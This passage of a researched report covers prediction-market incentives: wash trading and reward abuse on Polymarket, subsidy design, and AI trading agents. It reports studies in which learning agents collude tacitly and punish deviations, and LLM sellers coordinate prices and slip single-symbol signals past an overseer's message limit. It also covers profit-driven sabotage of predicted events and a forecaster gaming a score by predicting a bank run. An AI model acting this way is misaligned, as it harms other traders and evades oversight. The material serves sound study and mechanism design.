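
They also left out gaps between the Yes and No prices of the same contract, because Polymarket shows one order book in two ways. In a week of data with 308 million messages, the two views matched except for 20 isolated glitches. The stricter estimate is better evidence of riskless profit, though it misses traders who assembled a set more slowly.

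Competition has since made arbitrage less profitable. Gebele and colleagues found that the median profit per conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to $0.08 by early 2026. With profits this small, arbitrageurs keep the prices of related contracts consistent at little cost to other traders.

### Paying for volume, quotes and accounts

An agent rewarded only for its trading profit has no reason to trade with itself, because its gains and losses would cancel out. It does have a reason if the exchange pays for activity and the reward is the change in the agent's account balance.

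Under an LMSR without fees, an agent can fake trading volume at no cost. The price pusher who bought 138.6 contracts for $91.60 got all of the money back by selling them before anyone else traded. An agent that does this 1,000 times generates about $183,000 in volume, counting both purchases and sales.

To create volume in an order book without taking any risk, the agent has to trade with a partner or with a second account of its own. This is called wash trading, and US law prohibits it. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in Polymarket's complete trading history from November 2022 to October 2025. During that period, Polymarket charged no transaction fees and did not check identities, and many users expected an airdrop, a free distribution of a new cryptocurrency to people who had been active on the site.

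The detection method starts by giving each account, or wallet, a score based on how much of its trading took place in markets where it closed its positions. Market makers also close positions often, but they trade with all kinds of people, whereas wash traders mostly trade with each other. The program therefore repeatedly updates each wallet's score:

xᵢ = ½(xᵢ⁰ + Σ bᵢⱼxⱼ),

where xᵢ⁰ is wallet i's starting score and bᵢⱼ is the fraction of its volume traded with wallet j. High-scoring partners keep a wallet's score high, and ordinary partners pull it down. The program flags a trade if both wallets score above a threshold, which it chooses for each market to separate suspected wash traders from everyone else.

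In one market, two wallets passed the same 7,291 shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour. They belonged to a group of 200 wallets that traded 116 million shares and lost a total of $57.86.

Overall, the program flagged 24% of all shares traded. The weekly share varied greatly:

| Period | Share of volume flagged |
|---|---:|
| December 2024 (peak) | Nearly 60% |
| May 2025 | Under 5% |
| Early October 2025 | About 20% |

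Over the whole period, the program flagged 45% of volume in sports markets, 17% in election markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets. Volume here is measured in shares, which can make the amounts of money seem larger than they were. For example, the program flagged 98.5% of the volume in a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election. Traders exchanged 326.5 million shares in that market, but the shares were so cheap that the total came to only $2.6 million.

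Nobody has a list of who owns the wallets, so these are estimates, and they may be too low. The program flagged none of the trades within one suspicious group of 1,816 wallets, and wash traders who know how it works could avoid detection by holding some positions until settlement. Less flagged trading in mid-2025 could therefore mean that wash trading fell or that traders got better at hiding it.

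Yash Kanoria, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading "doesn't add liquidity or information to the market". It can make a price look more trustworthy than it is, even when it doesn't distort the price. People often take high volume as a sign that a large crowd agrees, and Polymarket's home page ranked markets by volume over the previous 24 hours. A forecasting agent that gives more weight to prices in high-volume markets could make the same mistake.

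Rewards for posting offers have a better justification, because honest traders need someone to trade with. But *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found accounts that collected these rewards while preventing their matched trades from going through. Polymarket paid $13,398 in liquidity rewards to 1,567 such addresses. One received $4,426 without completing any trades. These sums are small, but they cover only one kind of abuse.

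Some accounts used the same weakness to cancel losing bets. Of the 287 positions that one account allowed to settle, 286 won. Judged only by its completed trades, it would have looked like a brilliant forecaster. Shen and colleagues say that Polymarket has made such cancellations harder but has not eliminated them.

Bonuses for new accounts are also easy to exploit. Suppose an exchange gives each new user $10 to bet with. Someone with two accounts can buy 20 Yes contracts with one and 20 No contracts with the other, at 50 cents each, and receive $20 whatever happens. Identity checks make this harder. Without them, accounts cost almost nothing. Sirolly and colleagues found one group of over 109,000 wallets trading mostly among themselves.

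### Fees and a smaller subsidy before announcements

The table shows how two remedies would affect the traders in the LMSR example. The first is a fee of 2 cents per contract, charged on both purchases and sales. The second cuts b from 100 to 10 just before the announcement.

| Trader | Expected profit, no remedy | With the fee | With b cut to 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Researcher, a week early (0.5 to 0.7) | $8.2 | $6.6 | $8.2 |
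| First news reader (0.5 to 0.95) | $49.5 | $44.0 | $4.9 |
| Analyst, after the news (0.95 to 0.97) | $0.49 | $0 | $0.05 |
| Wash trader, 1,000 round trips | $0 | −$5,545 | $0 |

The fee works well against wash trading, as long as the exchange doesn't pay more for volume than it charges. It does little about the news race and takes a larger share of the researcher's profit than of the news reader's. It also leaves small errors in the price, because nobody will pay a 2-cent fee to correct a 1-cent error.

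Cutting b solves more of the problem, and the sponsor can spend the savings on research. If b were 500 until just before the announcement and 10 from then on, the researcher would expect $41.1 and the first news reader $4.1. The sponsor's average cost would fall slightly, from $49.5 to $45.3, but its maximum loss would rise to $347.

*Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (Dudík, Frongillo and Wortman Vaughan, 2014) shows how to cut b without changing current prices. It also gives a more selective version for markets that cover many related events, such as all the medals at an Olympics. Just before one event's result comes out, the market maker stops paying for that result but continues to pay for information about everything else. This doesn't require knowing who won. Traders can then move the price of the finished event to 0 or 1 at almost no cost, but they make no profit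 by doing so.

The method has several limitations:

- The sponsor must know when the news will come. A surprise resignation would still start a race for the full subsidy.
- As with the discounted LMSR, late information earns little and late manipulation becomes cheaper.
- For some combinations of questions, no market maker can remove the payment for the announced fact and keep all the others intact. One example is a market on two events in which the announcement gives only the number of medals won across both.

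A sponsor could instead start with a small b and add to it over time, so that one early announcement cannot use up the whole subsidy. Early researchers would then earn less, and late additions can be expensive. Adding 10 to b when the price is 0.5 can cost the sponsor at most another $6.93, but adding it when the price is 0.95 can cost another $30 if the answer turns out to be No.

### Batched trading

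An exchange can also collect orders for a short interval and execute them together at a single price, so arriving a microsecond earlier within the interval makes no difference. In an order book run this way, traders who have read the same news must compete on price, so they bid close to 95 cents and the owners of outdated offers lose much less.

Under the LMSR, batching would only change who gets the money. If ten agents tried to move the price to 0.95 in the same batch, the sponsor would still pay $49.5, split among them. That would reduce the incentive to buy faster equipment, but the sponsor would learn nothing more.

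Batching also delays honest trades by half the interval on average. Aldridge reports that when the Taiwan Stock Exchange replaced frequent batch auctions with continuous trading in 2020, prices became significantly more efficient for small and medium-sized companies, but only marginally more efficient for large ones. Many prediction markets have few traders, like the smaller stocks, so batching might harm them most. But individual investors in smaller Taiwanese stocks lost more after the change, while faster traders gained.

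### Combining linked questions

If ten candidates compete for one office, a sponsor can put them all in a single LMSR market. The formula keeps their prices adding up to $1, which removes arbitrage between them, and a trade based on news about one candidate automatically changes the prices of the others. With b = 100, the sponsor can lose at most $230. With ten separate Yes/No markets, each opening at 0.1, the sponsor could lose up to $325.

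This becomes difficult when the questions can combine freely. Twenty Yes/No questions have over a million possible combinations of answers, and a full LMSR needs a price for each. The sponsor also has to find out which questions are linked. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to check 46,360 pairs of election markets. It classified 1,576 as dependent, a program narrowed these to 374, and a manual check left 13. Current models would probably do better, but a mistaken link would force honest traders to accept a false relationship between prices.

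Exchanges with order books can instead let traders convert one set of contracts into an equivalent set. Polymarket allows this in only one direction, from No contracts to Yes contracts plus cash. In order-book data from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 periods with a price gap that traders could close through this conversion, and 2,098 with a gap that would have needed the reverse conversion. This difference would be expected if traders close gaps more readily when they can get their money back immediately, though the comparison doesn't prove that conversion caused it.

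Gebele and colleagues built a working prototype of the missing conversion. It would need a final list of possible outcomes, and markets with very many outcomes would remain expensive to convert. Kalshi has a simpler system that returns money tied up in overlapping positions, but traders who use it may later face restrictions on selling those positions.

### Paying for accuracy or evidence

A sponsor could replace volume bonuses with a payment for how much each trade improved the price, measured once the outcome is known. A wash trader who moves the price up and back down would earn nothing, but neither would an honest market maker who posts useful offers all day without changing the price. Traders would also have to wait for their money, and the amount would depend more on luck. Sirolly and colleagues suggest judging a market's overall activity by open interest, the total value of contracts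 still outstanding, because wash traders cannot inflate it without limit by reusing the same money.

Judging trades by their later accuracy doesn't solve the news race, since the first reader's price of 0.95 is accurate. The sponsor would need to compare each trade with a simple forecaster's prediction from the same public news. If that prediction is also 0.95, the news reader earns nothing and the analyst who justifies 0.97 still earns $0.49. But the sponsor has to pay for the comparison forecaster, and agents could profit from its predictable mistakes.

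*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes an automated market maker that takes evidence as well as trades. Good evidence makes the price more responsive, so a trader who supplies it needs fewer contracts to move the price to her estimate. Under the proposal's assumptions, submitting her evidence with an honest trade is at least close to her most profitable option. But honest traders would have to reveal how they know something, which could expose a source or method they want to reuse. The market would also have to score the quality of evidence, and an agent trained on profit would have a reason to learn what raises that score.

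## Collusion between trading agents

Trading agents that have the same private information can raise their profits by all trading on it less than they would if they competed. None of them has to lie or place a false order. But the price then moves less, so outsiders learn less from it.

### Why restraint pays

Economists usually study collusion between traders in a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. An asset is worth v more than its usual price, and only the informed traders know v. Noise traders add random orders, which hide the informed ones. A market maker sees the total of all orders, y, but not who placed them, and sets the price λy above its usual level, where λ measures price impact. An informed trader who orders x units earns (v − λy)x. A larger order therefore earns money on more units but gets a worse price on all of them.

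A trader's intensity is the size of its order per unit of v. Tran and Yu give benchmarks for a market in which v and the noise orders vary equally. A lone informed trader earns most at an intensity of 1. Two competing traders each choose 0.71. If they form a cartel to maximise their combined profit, each chooses 0.53 and earns 9/8 of what it would earn by competing.

If two traders have a combined intensity of B, the price moves on average a fraction λB of the way to the true value, and their combined profit is proportional to λB(1 − λB). This is highest when λB is 1/2, so a cartel moves the price halfway. A competing trader ignores how its orders worsen its rival's price, and two such traders move the price two thirds of the way. The ratio of the cartel's profit to the competing traders' combined profit is therefore (1/2 × 1/2)/(2/3 × 1/3) = 9/8.

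Suppose a contract usually trades at 50 cents and both traders know it is worth 62. The table gives profits as multiples of the competitive profit. In the last row, the first trader places its most profitable order while the second still holds back.

| Behaviour | Average price | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both compete | 58 cents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both hold back | 56 cents | 1.13 | 1.13 |
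| The first cheats | 57.5 cents | 1.27 | 0.84 |

Noise also makes the price less informative. An observer who knew the traders' strategies could use the total orders to remove 67% of the uncertainty about v (measured as variance) if the traders competed, but only 53% if they formed a cartel.

These figures hold only if λ stays the same. If the market maker noticed the restraint and adjusted λ, the cartel's advantage would shrink from 12.5% to about 6%.

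Agents with the same information have less reason to hold back in an LMSR market than in a Kyle market. If they are the only traders in the LMSR market, their combined profit is highest on average when the final price is right. In the Kyle market, informed traders profit from other people's orders and earn less on each one if they move the price, so holding back is more profitable.

Either trader in a cartel could earn more by cheating and trading more aggressively. Collusion therefore lasts only if the threat of retaliation deters both traders or if neither discovers that cheating is more profitable.

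### Two ways for Q-learners to collude

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found both in simulations. Their market has a new asset in every period, like a series of contracts close to expiry, and includes "information-insensitive" investors, who ignore news, buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above. The informed traders are Q-learning algorithms whose inputs are the asset's current value and the previous period's price and value. They cannot communicate, and each one's only reward is its own profit.

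When there was little noise and many information-insensitive investors, two Q-learners closed about 75% of the gap between competitive and cartel profits, earning about 10% more than they would have by competing. They did this by punishing aggressive trading, which Dou and colleagues showed by shifting the price with an unexpected noise order. The agents did not react when the order was 0.25% of the size of an agent's usual order. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both traded more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts each time, and lost profit as a result. When the researchers removed the last price from the agents' memory, the extra profit disappeared. This is strong evidence that the agents used prices to detect cheating.

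The agents learned this without reasoning about threats. Early in training, when they acted mostly at random, aggressive orders earned the most. Once both agents favoured such orders, profits fell. Each agent then found through occasional experiments that holding back earned more after periods in which the price had moved only moderately. When both agents held back, price moves stayed moderate, which reinforced the habit. After a large price move, aggressive trading still looked best to the agents, and their return to it served as the punishment.

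With more noise, the agents could no longer tell from the price whether a rival had cheated. They still earned more than they would have by competing, because of a learning bias. Suppose an agent places a large order and noise traders happen to trade in the same direction. The price moves against the agent, it loses money, and it stops placing large orders, so it often never learns that the loss was bad luck. If noise traders happen to trade the other way, the agent makes an unusually large profit and repeats the order until it learns that the profit was luck. Larger orders are more exposed to bad luck, so the agents abandon too many of them. When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade more aggressively for a period, it made more money and its rival did not react.

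More noise weakens collusion through punishment but strengthens collusion through bias. Agents that care less about future profit collude less through punishment, but about as much through bias. Raising the number of informed agents from two to nine weakened both kinds, though under low noise the decline began only at about four agents.

Dou and colleagues measure the damage in three ways:

- Price informativeness is the variance of the informed traders' orders divided by the variance of the noise orders.
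- Mispricing is the distance between the asset's value and its average price at that value.
- Liquidity measures how little an extra noise order changes the position that the market maker has to hold.

More collusion meant less informative prices, more mispricing and lower liquidity, whichever mechanism caused the collusion. The loss of information can be larger than the gain in profit. In the low-noise market, if both agents cut their trading equally and λ stays the same, a profit 75% of the way to the cartel's implies a cut of 12.5%. That cut lowers informativeness by 23% and raises mispricing by 25%.

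These results come from simple agents trained for between 20 million and 50 billion periods. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the wider field, finds little evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices. It also describes research in which collusion broke down when agents moved from their training environment to the market. However, Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train trading programs in simulations, where long training is easy.

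Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. The objection matters for the law and for choosing a remedy, since preventing agents from retaliating doesn't correct a learning bias. In either case, though, people who rely on the price are missing information.

### Testing whether anyone punishes cheating

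High profits alone cannot show which mechanism produced them. Tran and Yu therefore reserve "collusion" for cases in which agents enforce their restraint, and they test for enforcement directly. They copy a running market, including every agent's history and all future random draws, then force an agent in one copy to deviate for a single period. Any later difference between the copies must come from that deviation, apart from small inconsistencies in how the models run.

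For example, two firms in a pricing market might both charge 1.81. In a copy of this market, one firm cuts its price to 1.63. If its rival would otherwise have stayed at 1.81 but also charges 1.63 in the next period, the rival has matched the cut in full. The response counts as enforcement only if it is stronger than that of a rival that only maximises its current profit, and if the cut is not profitable for the firm that made it.

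Tran and Yu checked the method on language models they had told to punish deviations, and it detected the punishment. They also ran agents that could not collude, such as lone traders, to see which results could arise without any strategy.

### Trading agents that ignored their rivals

In the Kyle market, Tran and Yu's Q-learners cut their trading by 86% of the difference between the competitive and cartel levels. When one learner was forced to deviate, its rival never reacted, and the deviator gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. The learners had cut their trading because of the learning bias that Dou and colleagues had described, which disappeared when the learners also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed. With a tenth as much noise, the rival did react, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. This is consistent with the study by Dou and colleagues, whose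 agents learned to punish only when there were many information-insensitive investors. Tran and Yu's market has none.

Tran and Yu also trained small language models on trading profit in self-play, where every trader is a copy of the model being trained. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, learned to order exactly the value stated in its prompt. In a market with twice the usual noise, two copies earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would earn. But neither copy reacted when the other deviated, and the model traded the same way when it was the only trader.

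Whether this habit looks like collusion depends on the market. With twice the usual noise, competing traders would each choose an intensity of 1.41, so an intensity of 1 is restrained. With the usual noise, they would choose 0.71, so an intensity of 1 would be too aggressive. The larger Qwen3-1.7B traded close to the competitive level. The result is good evidence that training on profit can produce cartel-level profits without enforcement, but weak evidence that it usually does.

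Models that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train earned no more than the competitive profit in the Kyle market. In 24 tests where the traders could see each other's orders, no rival reacted significantly to a deviation. When Qwen3-8B traders could exchange messages, 79% to 84% of the messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat and no trader punished a deviation.

### Pricing agents that learned from different rivals

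Tran and Yu's clearest evidence that agents learn to enforce collusion comes from a separate game in which two firms set prices and customers tend to prefer the cheaper one. The game has no private information, so it shows what agents can learn about rivals through training but not how market prices lose information.

Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B against three kinds of opponent. The first was a copy of itself. The second always copied the agent's last price, a strategy called tit-for-tat. The third was a cheater that undercut the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half of all periods. The agent could stop the cheating for ten periods by starting a costly price war. After training, they paired each agent with a copy of itself. The table shows the first training run against each kind of opponent. A price index of 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, and the profit index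 uses the same scale for profits.

| Opponent in training | Price index | Profit index | Share of a 10% price cut that the rival matches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Copy of itself | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0% |
| Cheater | 1.16 | 0.96 | 100% |

In self-play, the agent learned to set its price a fixed amount above its cost and ignore its rival. Against tit-for-tat, it learned that undercutting leads to lower prices later, so it kept its own price high. But tit-for-tat never cuts first, so the agent never learned to respond to a cut. Against the cheater, it learned to match its opponent's price cuts. Two copies of this agent discouraged each other from cutting prices, although training had never rewarded them for discouraging cuts.

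The enforcement was fragile, appearing in only four of nine runs with different random seeds, and narrowly in two of those. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of runs with enforcement is 14% to 79%. Price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them, but cuts of 20% lost money. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war.

Starting a price war would have earned an agent more than matching the cheater's price cuts, but no language model discovered this unaided. The nine Qwen3-0.6B agents each tried a war 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cheat. The training method compares several attempts at the same situation and reinforces the better ones, so an agent learns nothing about a response that is missing from all of those attempts. Q-learners, which try every price, discovered the war in 49 of 50 runs, but needed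 30 times as much experience. When Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the language model's responses with a war, the model learned to start wars in all four runs, though in three of them it did so mostly in situations like those where the researchers had forced it to.

Training therefore taught the agents to do what their opponents made profitable, but only if the agents already tried it fairly often. This limit may be less reassuring for more capable models, which can think of more strategies. Untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters tried the war no more often than the trained ones, but Tran and Yu did not train any model above 4 billion.

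### What myopic credit changes

Tran and Yu repeated some of the training with myopic agents. In the pricing game, this prevented the high prices. Myopic agents kept undercutting tit-for-tat until prices reached the competitive level, and copies of a myopic agent trained against the cheater ended up with a price index of only 0.05.

In the Kyle market, myopic credit did not reduce the agents' restraint. The language model learned the same habit of ordering exactly the stated value, and the myopic Q-learner held back even more than the forward-looking one. Consistent with this, Dou and colleagues found that the learning bias barely depends on how much an agent values future profit. Removing credit for rivals' later responses can stop an agent from learning to hold back to avoid punishment, but restraint that comes from a habit or a biased estimate doesn't depend on those responses.

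### Communication between sellers

Agents can coordinate more directly by sending messages. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) ran markets with five sellers and five buyers, all language models. Each unit cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In some sessions, each seller could message the other sellers once per round. The researchers did not train the models on their profits.

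| Condition | Average trade price | Total profit |
|---|---:|---:|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from a chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could communicate asked for higher prices and coordinated more in their written plans, but they earned less on average, apparently because they sold fewer units. With only ten sessions per condition, the confidence intervals for profit overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, training on profit might discourage this kind of coordination unless the sellers also learned to set prices that buyers would accept.

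In a message, the chief executive said that management was tracking the average price of each seller's trades and would decommission sellers without healthy margins. The sellers raised their prices, but their total profit did not clearly improve. Oversight lowered prices when sellers were not under this pressure, but made almost no difference when they were. After the overseer limited messages to five characters, some sellers tried to coordinate with single symbols, such as a downward arrow.

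Agrawal and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind current models. Their experiment had no hidden information about the asset's value, so it shows how sellers might coordinate on prices but not how much information a market would lose.

Behaviour that looks collusive may just be poor trading. Agrawal and colleagues give one-cent price cuts as an example of how sellers might signal a wish to cooperate. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) describes similar one-cent moves by both buyers and sellers in a classic laboratory market. GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers a cent at a time without reaching a deal, and completed only 2.2 to 3.8 of the six expected trades per round. None of the three models tested brought prices as close to the competitive level as people had in the original 1962 experiment. A slow approach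 to the competitive price is therefore weak evidence of collusion.

### Copies of one model in the same market

Developers can sell one model to many traders, who may then make similar mistakes without knowing about each other. Shared mistakes do not cancel out the way random ones tend to. Aldridge describes an experiment in which programs that bid at random, but could not trade at a loss, used the market almost as efficiently as people.

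Suppose n agents make forecasts whose errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of r between any two agents. The variance of the error in their average forecast is

σ²[r + (1 − r)/n].

Averaging 100 agents reduces the variance by 99% if r, the correlation between agents, is 0. If r is 0.5, the reduction is only 49.5%, and the 100 agents are about as informative as two independent ones. The market would look busy, and the agreement between so many accounts could make the price seem more reliable than it is.

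Training on trading profit may not correct an error that all the agents share. If everyone in the market uses a copy of the same model and sees the same news, they may all accept the same wrong price. Nobody then has a reason to trade, so nobody loses money and there are no losses to train on. An outsider with a better forecast could profit by trading against the copies, which would eventually improve by training on their losses.

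Copies of the same model can also show the same restraint, as the Qwen3-0.6B traders did. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) mentions research by Cao and Hu in which a shared AI model raised prices above the competitive level by correlating the sellers' choices. That result is about pricing, but trading firms that use the same supplier could end up with correlated orders for the same reason. In a March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues compare a shared foundation model to a "hub-and-spoke" cartel, in which firms coordinate through a common supplier. All the agents in their simulations used the same algorithm and settings. In Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, an interview with two of the researchers, Goldstein says such similarity helps collusion but is not necessary for it.

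A developer could also create a cartel through the choice of reward. If one firm runs two copies of an agent and trains both on their combined profit, the best intensity for each is 0.53 instead of 0.71. Neither copy can then increase its reward by cheating, so the cartel holds without punishment.

### Many rivals and free entry

Real markets may have many more than two informed traders, and high profits attract others. In the contract example, suppose a third trader also knows that the contract is worth 62 cents and joins the two who are holding back. If the first two don't react and λ stays the same, the third trader's best intensity is also 0.53. The average price rises from 56 to 59 cents, which is closer to the contract's value than the 58 cents that two competitors would produce, and the first two traders' profits halve.

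This is a serious objection to worries about fixed habits. If λ stays the same as traders are added, the intensity of 0.53 that a cartel of two would choose is exactly what three competing traders would choose, and more aggressive than four would choose. Agents that ignore their rivals cannot reduce their trading to protect a cartel, so adding informed traders would improve the price even if the new traders were copies with the same habit.

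Collusion may also be harder when the agents differ from each other. In a pricing experiment in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two identical language-model agents that valued future profits began to collude after 195 rounds on average. When one of them faced a Q-learner, they did not develop sustained collusion. But mixing agents does not guarantee less collusion. Agrawal's mixed groups of GPT-4.1 and Claude sellers had the highest average profit of the three groups compared, although the differences were well within the margin of error.

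Dou and colleagues argue in the March 2025 version that traders might avoid better algorithms because an upgrade would start a race that destroys everybody's profit. This seems doubtful, because trading firms face the same problem with faster connections and buy them anyway. The first firm to upgrade gains at the others' expense.

Competition is less reliable at preventing collusion when information is expensive or markets are small. The third trader in the example earns only half as much as each cartel member did before it arrived, which may not cover the cost of learning that the contract is worth 62 cents. A prediction market on a company's launch date may have only two or three well-informed traders, and copies of one model may run all of them. Researchers have studied larger markets less. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents*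 (2024) simulates 100 learning traders and notes that earlier research on collusion in financial markets typically used fewer than ten.

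## Influencing the event being predicted

An agent that bets that a launch will be late can make money by delaying it. Its profit is the same whether it predicted the delay or caused it, and the closing price can be accurate in both cases. This differs from bluffing, spoofing and collusion, which distort prices but don't change the event.

### When interfering pays

Suppose an agent owns N contracts that each pay $1 if an event happens. An action that costs c and raises the event's probability by Δp is profitable on average if

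N Δp > c.

An action that makes the event 5 percentage points more likely is worth $100 to an agent holding 2,000 contracts. The cost c includes only what reduces the agent's reward. A late launch may cost the company a million dollars, but that loss doesn't reduce a reward based on trading profit.

In an order book, the agent first has to find people who will sell it that many contracts. An LMSR market maker sells to anyone. A trader who can decide the outcome buys until the price is almost 1 and earns nearly

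b ln(1/r),

where r is the outcome's probability when she starts buying. With b = 100, that is $230 for an outcome at 0.1 and only $10.5 for an outcome at 0.9. If everybody expects the product to launch on time and the market opens at 0.9, a developer who can guarantee the launch earns $10.5, while a developer who can prevent it earns 22 times as much. Preventing a launch is usually easier too. Few developers would risk their jobs for $230, but an agent rewarded only for profit has no job to lose.

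If nobody else has traded, a saboteur's profit comes entirely from the sponsor's subsidy and cannot exceed it. A sponsor who doubles b to attract better research also doubles the profit from sabotage. Once others have traded, their money adds to that profit. Suppose a market opens at 0.5 and honest traders lower the price to 0.1. Someone who then buys Yes shares and forces that outcome earns $230, with $69 coming from the sponsor and $161 from the honest traders.

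A trader who can influence an event only slightly gains little from doing so if she starts without a position. If the price is correctly at 0.5 and she can raise the probability to 0.55, she expects to earn 50 cents from the LMSR. But if she already owns 1,000 contracts, the same action makes them worth $50 more. Large holdings are therefore a warning sign even when the owner has little influence.

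### Payments that do not reward sabotage

A sponsor who pays for predictions can try to choose payments that never make a harmful action profitable. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) call the sponsor the principal and such payments principal-aligned. Their examples of markets that could reward harmful actions are a market on terrorist attacks and a company's market on its own product release.

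For a single forecaster, an aligned rule is easy to write down. Let q be the stated probability of an on-time launch, and pay 1 + 2q − q² dollars if the launch is on time and 1 − q² if it is late. Someone who believes p expects

1 + 2pq − q²,

which is highest at q = p, where it equals 1 + p². Honesty is still the best policy, and the payment now rises with the chance of a launch. Sabotage that cuts this chance from 0.9 to 0 cuts the forecaster's expected payment from $1.81 to $1. An ordinary Brier reward of one minus the squared error would rise from 0.91 to 1, because sabotage makes the outcome certain.

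The aligned rule is harder to use with many forecasters. If traders shared it in sequence, as they share the logarithmic rule under the LMSR, someone who lowered the estimate from r to q would receive 2(r − q) more for a late launch than for a punctual one. A trader who sincerely expected a delay would then have a reason to cause it. The sponsor can prevent this by paying each forecaster separately, but Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, any aligned mechanism costs on the order of n times as much in the worst case. For 100 employees, a maximum subsidy of $69 could grow to several thousand dollars.

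The sponsor must also know which actions are harmful, which is clear for a product launch but not for an election. When Shi and colleagues allow for some uncertainty about what the sponsor wants and for limits on what forecasters can do, they find a similar overpayment.

Participants will act truthfully in the stage that decides the outcome if that stage is suitably designed and there is a limit on how much each person can bet, according to a 2017 result by Freeman and colleagues. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) describes this result.

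### Traders who also vote on the outcome

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) studies a market with two traders whose votes decide the outcome. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a private opinion of a project. Alice trades first, Bob may trade after her, and then both vote. The contract pays $1 if both vote Yes, 50 cents if they disagree and nothing if both vote No. The market uses a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) with liquidity parameter b = 100, and the price opens at 50 cents.

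Once Alice has raised the price, she profits from a Yes vote and will cast one whatever she thinks of the project. Bob can join her by voting Yes and moving the price to 1, or oppose her by voting No and moving it back to 0.5. If Alice has set the price at 0.8, Bob earns $22.3 either way. If she has set it between 0.5 and 0.8, he earns more by joining her.

Alice therefore moves the price to 0.8, earning $47.0 and leaving $22.3 for Bob. Together they take the full $69.3 subsidy without talking to each other. The closing price matches the vote exactly, but Bob's opinion affects neither. If Alice thinks Bob is more likely to dislike the project, she moves the price to 0.2 instead and they both vote No. A company would learn very little from this vote about whether the project is good.

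If Bob is very unlikely to trade, Alice does better by moving the price to her honest estimate of the result, since Bob votes sincerely if he stays out of the market. In one example with a quadratic scoring rule, where Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob likes the project, the collusive strategy is the equilibrium unless Bob's chance of trading is below about 5%.

The model has only two traders with equal power over the result, so we can infer little from it about large elections. It is a better fit for a small committee or two agents that a company has put in charge of the same project.

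### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

A forecast can change an event merely by being public. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives the example of a high inflation forecast that makes people buy goods early, which drives up prices. In one of Chan's models, a forecast q changes the event's probability from p to

αq + (1 − α)p,

where α measures the forecast's influence. Suppose p is 0.7 and α is 0.2. An honest forecast of 0.7 leaves the probability at 0.7. Under the Brier score, however, the best forecast is 0.767, which raises the probability to 0.713. The forecast is now wrong by 5 points, but the event has become more predictable, so the expected penalty falls from 0.210 to 0.207.

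Chan proves that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1. In this model, forecasters exaggerate in whichever direction they already lean. In another model, a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain, for instance because the favourite's supporters don't bother to vote, so forecasters understate their confidence.

Chan's remedy is to pay forecasters a flat fee and penalise any who are caught misreporting in an audit. But the auditor would need some idea of the honest forecast, and Chan doubts that the method would work for algorithms.

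Some events have several forecasts that would each come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money, so a forecast of p makes the probability of a run

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

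A forecast is accurate only if f(p) = p, which requires one of the three brackets to be zero. The accurate forecasts, called fixed points, are therefore 10%, 60% and 90%. The table compares them with two inaccurate forecasts.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
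| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI could publish an honest forecast of a 10% chance of a run, and the bank would probably survive. But it gets the best score by announcing that a run is certain, because the announcement makes a run almost certain. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes false certainty without limit, the AI's best forecast would be about 97%, but the bank would be hardly any safer.

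For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some scoring rules keep the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point. These rules still favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so the forecaster has a reason to bring about an extreme result. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

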